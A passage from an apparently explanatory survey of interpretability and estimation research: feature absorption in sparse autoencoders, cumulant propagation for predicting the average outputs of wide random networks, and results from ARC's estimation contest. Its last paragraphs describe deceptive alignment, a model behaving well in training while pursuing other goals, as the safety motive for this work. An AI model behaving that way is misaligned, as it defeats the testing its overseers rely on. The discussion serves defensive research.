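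Two methods from 2026 target absorption directly. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts patterns of co-occurrence in the training text and reports less absorption on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. *C²R* adds a penalty that encourages latents to behave consistently across examples. On the first-letter task, absorption for rare letters such as Q and X was below 10 percent, no worse than for common letters. These results are encouraging, but spelling is an unusually clear hierarchy, so lower absorption there does not establish that a dictionary is correct for other kinds of features.

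### Is there a true list of features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the autoencoders are at fault, because they fail on the synthetic benchmark even though every feature in it is a single direction by construction. The failures therefore can't be explained entirely by language models storing information in some other way. But the benchmark does not show that language models represent every feature as a single direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be single directions. The months arranged in a circle are a possible example.

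Even when features rarely occur together, the right level of detail is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues proved that in this case the data determine the smallest list of features, up to order and scale. But their definition still allows larger lists that split a feature into parts, as when "punctuation" becomes separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study that doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of all latents in the larger one represented new concepts. Latents can also break down into simpler ones. For example, a latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes such decomposition as a sign that some superposition remains in the dictionary.

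Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often find different features, which is another reason to doubt them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces some of this disagreement to a few huge activations, which in some models put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. Each run reconstructed that direction from a different set of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately, the share of top latents that matched rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Latents that match across runs may still be wrong, because hedging and absorption lower the loss in every run and could produce the same wrong latents each time.

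It is possible to test whether a model uses a particular direction without a complete list. In the "short" experiment, a classifier trained on labelled words was used to find the "starts with S" direction. Removing that direction from the absorbing latent eliminated the latent's effect on spelling. This is good evidence that the model uses the general feature, even though no latent in the dictionary detects it reliably. But the method works only for features that someone has already thought to label, and sparse autoencoders are meant to find the others.

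## Can the missing correlations be put back systematically?

In wide, shallow networks with random weights, the missing correlations can be put back by calculating how they carry from layer to layer. With the same amount of compute, this calculation predicts a network's average output more accurately than running the network on random inputs. With 32 layers of 256 neurons, running the network is still more accurate. Using the calculation on trained networks would also require identifying which of millions of higher-order correlations matter.

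The repairs in earlier sections, such as the few non-Gaussian directions added to Gaussian features or the memory term in dynamical mean-field theory, each suit one kind of model. Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure that starts by assuming independence and corrects itself when someone points out a correlation.

### Estimates that arguments can revise

Christiano and colleagues call such a procedure a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of the quantity. Unlike a proof checker, which can't establish a claim without a complete proof, it always returns a number, even when given no arguments.

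One of their examples is a logic circuit with three random input bits. Its final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does. Treating all the gates as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, so the final gate's chance is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47 percent. But the AND gates share an input, which makes them agree more often, and the true figure is 25 percent. An argument about the shared input should lower the estimate.

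They list six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- Given a proof that a quantity cannot be negative, the estimate is not negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

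They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because no estimator could guarantee that. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or -1, with nothing known about any of them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both -1, the true sum is -1, so the proof has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

### Why the simple candidate fails

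"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" offers cumulant propagation as a candidate method. It goes through a calculation one operation at a time, estimating the means, covariances and higher cumulants of the intermediate results. A heuristic argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the method sets all the others to zero. This generalises the presumption of independence, because independent variables have zero covariance and zero higher joint cumulants.

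The candidate meets every condition except the one about proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the method tracks a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not the one between X and Z. Setting that one to zero gives

E[(X - 2Y + Z)²] = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2,

although a square cannot have a negative average. If X and Z both follow Y this closely, their covariance must be at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues think the best guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42.

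Tracking every covariance avoids this problem, but the same problem arises with higher cumulants, where they know of no remedy without an exponential increase in computation. Replacing negative estimates with zero would discard the information behind them and break the rule for sums.

### From one layer to the next

A method that fails as a general estimator can still work well on a specific problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layered networks. The task is to estimate the average output of one randomly initialised network over standard Gaussian inputs, given its weights. The network has L hidden layers of n neurons each, and its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n.

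The calculation begins with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ to

Wμ  and  WΣWᵀ.

This step is exact. Third cumulants transform in the same way with three copies of W, fourth cumulants with four, and so on.

The activation function requires an approximation. The simplest version treats the neurons' sums as jointly Gaussian and computes the mean of each output from the mean and variance of its sum. For a ReLU neuron whose sum has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean output is 0.40σ. The method then passes the new means and covariances to the next weight matrix and repeats the process until it reaches the network's output.

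Covariances matter even when the goal is only a mean, because the mean output of a neuron depends on the variance of its sum, which depends on the covariances in the layer below. At width 256, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√256, or 0.0625. This looks negligible, but suppose 256 neurons each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.0625. The variance of their average is

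(1 + 255 × 0.0625)/256 = 16.9/256,

which is about 17 times the value for independent neurons. The correlations are small, but the covariance matrix has 65,280 entries off the diagonal and only 256 on it.

Random weights of both signs cancel much of this effect, but ignoring these correlations would still typically make the calculated variance of a neuron's sum in the next layer wrong by about 9 percent.

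### When the same neuron appears twice

If C is the covariance between the sums of neurons i and j, the covariance between their outputs is

a_i a_j C + b_i b_j C²/2 + …,

where a_i and b_i are the averages of the first and second derivatives of the activation function at neuron i. For ReLU neurons whose sums have mean 0 and variance 1, this is 0.25C + 0.08C² plus smaller terms. With C = 0.0625, the second term is only 2 percent of the first, so Wu and colleagues keep just the first. The omitted terms shrink further as the network widens.

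For the variance of a single neuron, i = j and C = 1, so the first term gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.34. Widening the network does not reduce this error, because C stays at 1.

Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances directly, as the average squared output minus the square of the average output. They treat higher cumulants similarly whenever a neuron appears more than once. For example, they rewrite the third cumulant of two copies of output s_i and one of s_j as

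Cov(s_i², s_j) - 2E[s_i] Cov(s_i, s_j),

so that each covariance involves two different neurons. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one number that summarises the next order. A version that tracks only means, for instance, also carries the average variance. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

### Faster than sampling

In a wide random network, cumulants of different neurons get smaller with each order. At width 256, they are typically around 0.06 for two neurons, 0.004 for three and 0.0002 for four. Tracking all cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of about 1/n^K, where n is the width.

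Sampling runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, which gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/N. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a target error of 1/n² or smaller, the fastest version of cumulant propagation needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions. It also leaves out constant factors, which can grow with depth, so it can't be used to work out how wide a particular network must be for cumulant propagation to be faster.

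They tested the method on ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover, and measured the true averages with 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions needed roughly 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy, and in some cases even fewer. With two hidden layers, they needed about 1,000 times fewer. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth cumulants did worse than sampling.

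These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was generally smaller, partly because some of the code was inefficient.

### Rare events

Sampling is especially poor at estimating small probabilities. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 570,000 and a researcher draws 5,695 samples. About 99 times out of 100, the event never occurs and the estimate is zero. The rest of the time, the estimate is about 100 times too high. The root mean squared error of this method is ten times that of always guessing zero.

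Wu and colleagues tested this case by replacing the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when a neuron's sum exceeds 3. Cumulant propagation up to third order had a relative error below 30 percent at probabilities this small, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried, down to probabilities nearly 100 times smaller.

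Third cumulants help because a small asymmetry has a large effect on probabilities far from the mean. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, and adding a third cumulant of 0.1 raises that probability by about 44 percent. Wu and colleagues estimated the tail less accurately when they calculated it from a Gaussian fitted to samples than when they included a third cumulant.

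This approach should work best when the tail is a mild distortion of a Gaussian one. But a rare event can also have its own mechanism, as in an example from Christiano and colleagues. Fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions. If the balls are independent, any bias towards the left half disappears exponentially fast. But if all 15 happen to be moving almost straight up and down the table, they may not cross the middle or collide by time t. The chance of this falls only as 1/t^15, so for large t it accounts for most of the remaining bias. An estimate that treats the balls as independent misses this case.

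### The ratio of depth to width

Perturbative finite-width theory is another way to restore missing correlations. It starts from the infinite-width limit, in which the neurons of a random network are independent Gaussian variables for any one input, and adds corrections in powers of 1/n.

The first correction comes from a quantity that all the neurons in a layer share. In a ReLU network with weights of variance 2/n, let q be the average squared output of a layer for one fixed input. Given q, the sums in the next layer are independent Gaussians with variance 2q. But q varies between random networks, so these sums tend to be large or small in magnitude together, which makes them dependent even though they are uncorrelated.

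Each layer multiplies the average of q² by 1 + 5/n while leaving the average of q unchanged. At width 256, the variance of q divided by its squared mean is therefore 0.08 after four layers and 0.86 after 32. To a first approximation, this ratio is 5L/n for L layers of width n, so the accuracy of the independent theory depends on depth divided by width.

Wu and colleagues point out that most theory of wide random networks averages over the weights for fixed inputs, whereas they fix the weights and average over inputs. Averaging over the weights can also show when a network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. For wide random networks with a natural choice of settings, this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard Gaussian input. Tanh meets this condition, as does ReLU with a suitable constant subtracted, but ordinary ReLU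 does not.

ReLU outputs have a positive average for every input, so even unrelated inputs produce signals with a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.68 after four. Subtracting 0.40 from each output, and rescaling the weights to keep the signal's size constant, keeps the signals from unrelated inputs uncorrelated. Any small correlation between two inputs then shrinks by about 27 percent per layer. A linear function with zero mean would leave that correlation unchanged, which is why the condition requires nonlinearity.

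This also affects how much there is to estimate. If a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent with mean zero, its average output is close to zero. But in a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, the squared average output is about 68 percent of the mean squared output.

For cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

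(L/n)^K.

At width 256, going from four hidden layers to 32 would raise this bound 64-fold if the method tracks covariances and 512-fold if it also tracks third cumulants. In tests with up to 12 hidden layers, the error grew roughly as L^K in the deeper networks. The relative error of sampling does not increase with depth. Wu and colleagues believe a sample-free method could also avoid this growth, but they have not found one.

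### Errors that cancel at 32 layers

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), opened a public contest on the problem in 2026. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and invites better ones. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons.

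In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) found that, at that depth, the version of cumulant propagation that tracks means and covariances had 39 times the error of his own sampling method. To find out why, he replaced parts of the calculation with their true values at every layer.

| Values replaced with the truth at every layer | Final mean squared error, in millionths |
|---|---|
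| None | 60 |
| Means | 1.64 |
| Variances | 180 |
| All variances and covariances | 100 |
| Sampling method, for comparison | 1.61 |

Correcting the covariances made the final estimate worse because the errors in the covariances had partly cancelled errors in the means. This is a practical example of a problem Christiano and colleagues described, in which a correct argument moves an estimate away from the truth.

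The final error came mainly from feeding each layer's errors into the next, rather than from the Gaussian approximation at any single layer. Given the true means and covariances of the previous layer, the approximation had an error of only 1.16 millionths at layer 32. Henry then fitted corrections to the errors the calculation made as it ran, which reduced the final error about eightfold. The corrected method was still less accurate than sampling alone, even though it used 4,096 random inputs to estimate higher cumulants.

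*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) combined cumulant propagation with corrections learned from other random networks, and used no samples when making an estimate. Its error was about four times that of an efficient sampling method given the same amount of computation. A similar method supplied with the true means and covariances at every layer would have been 4.7 times more accurate than sampling, so better covariances would be valuable if they could be computed efficiently enough. But carrying all the third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the total computation the contest allowed. A substitute that needed less computation captured only about half the variation in the third cumulants it was meant to track.

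The second phase used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, the same ratio of depth to width as four layers of 256. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took 75 percent of its estimate from covariance propagation and 25 percent from sampling. Its error was about 25 percent below its baseline. The combination would improve on propagation alone by this much if the two methods' errors were uncorrelated and sampling had three times the mean squared error of propagation. Combining the two methods can therefore help even when one is clearly better.

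### What training changes

All these results are for random weights, where higher cumulants are small and no particular one stands out. Training changes this because it aligns weights with the signals they carry. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network, so the algorithm would have to track them.

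A small example shows how much one such term can matter. Suppose three neurons carry two independent random bits, z₁ and z₂, and their product z₁z₂, each equal to 1 or -1. Every pair is uncorrelated, but the third cumulant of the three is 1, compared with about 0.004 for typical neurons in a random network of width 256. A neuron in the next layer computes

ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ - 2).

The AND of two random bits is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25. Covariance propagation treats the three signals in this example as independent Gaussians and predicts 0.11. Including their third cumulant raises the prediction to 0.19. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third cumulants and 183 million fourth cumulants, so the hard part is choosing which to include.

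ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order terms to track, and updating it after every gradient step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with the random network as the base case and the update as the inductive step. The advice plays the same role as the arguments in the 2022 framework.

The advice might take the form of a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this would work exactly as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A simple description of the weights would then not give a simple description of the signals that follow.

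Wu and colleagues report that Fischer and others trained small models on tasks such as MNIST by propagating the means and covariances of each class. Wu and colleagues also trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using gradient descent on the propagated estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the student's weights stop being random. Neither experiment tests whether advice can identify the important correlations in a large trained network.

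ARC's motive for this work is AI safety, particularly its worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Such a model might cause harm only in situations that never occur in testing. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the process ARC hopes for: detect structure as training adds it, turn that structure into advice, use the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. In principle, this could work without an example of the failure.

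The rare-event results make this idea more plausible, but the rare events in those tests came from the tails of random networks. A deceptive model would be more like the pool table, because a specific mechanism would produce the rare event. The estimate would then be only as good as the advice about that mechanism. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an unsolved problem, and this would include ordinary text and images.

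ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues add that the method must have access to the training history. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) examines a stronger conjecture, that such a method can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues found methods that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, so this speed-up is not guaranteed. The counterexample leaves open whether these methods can always match sampling.
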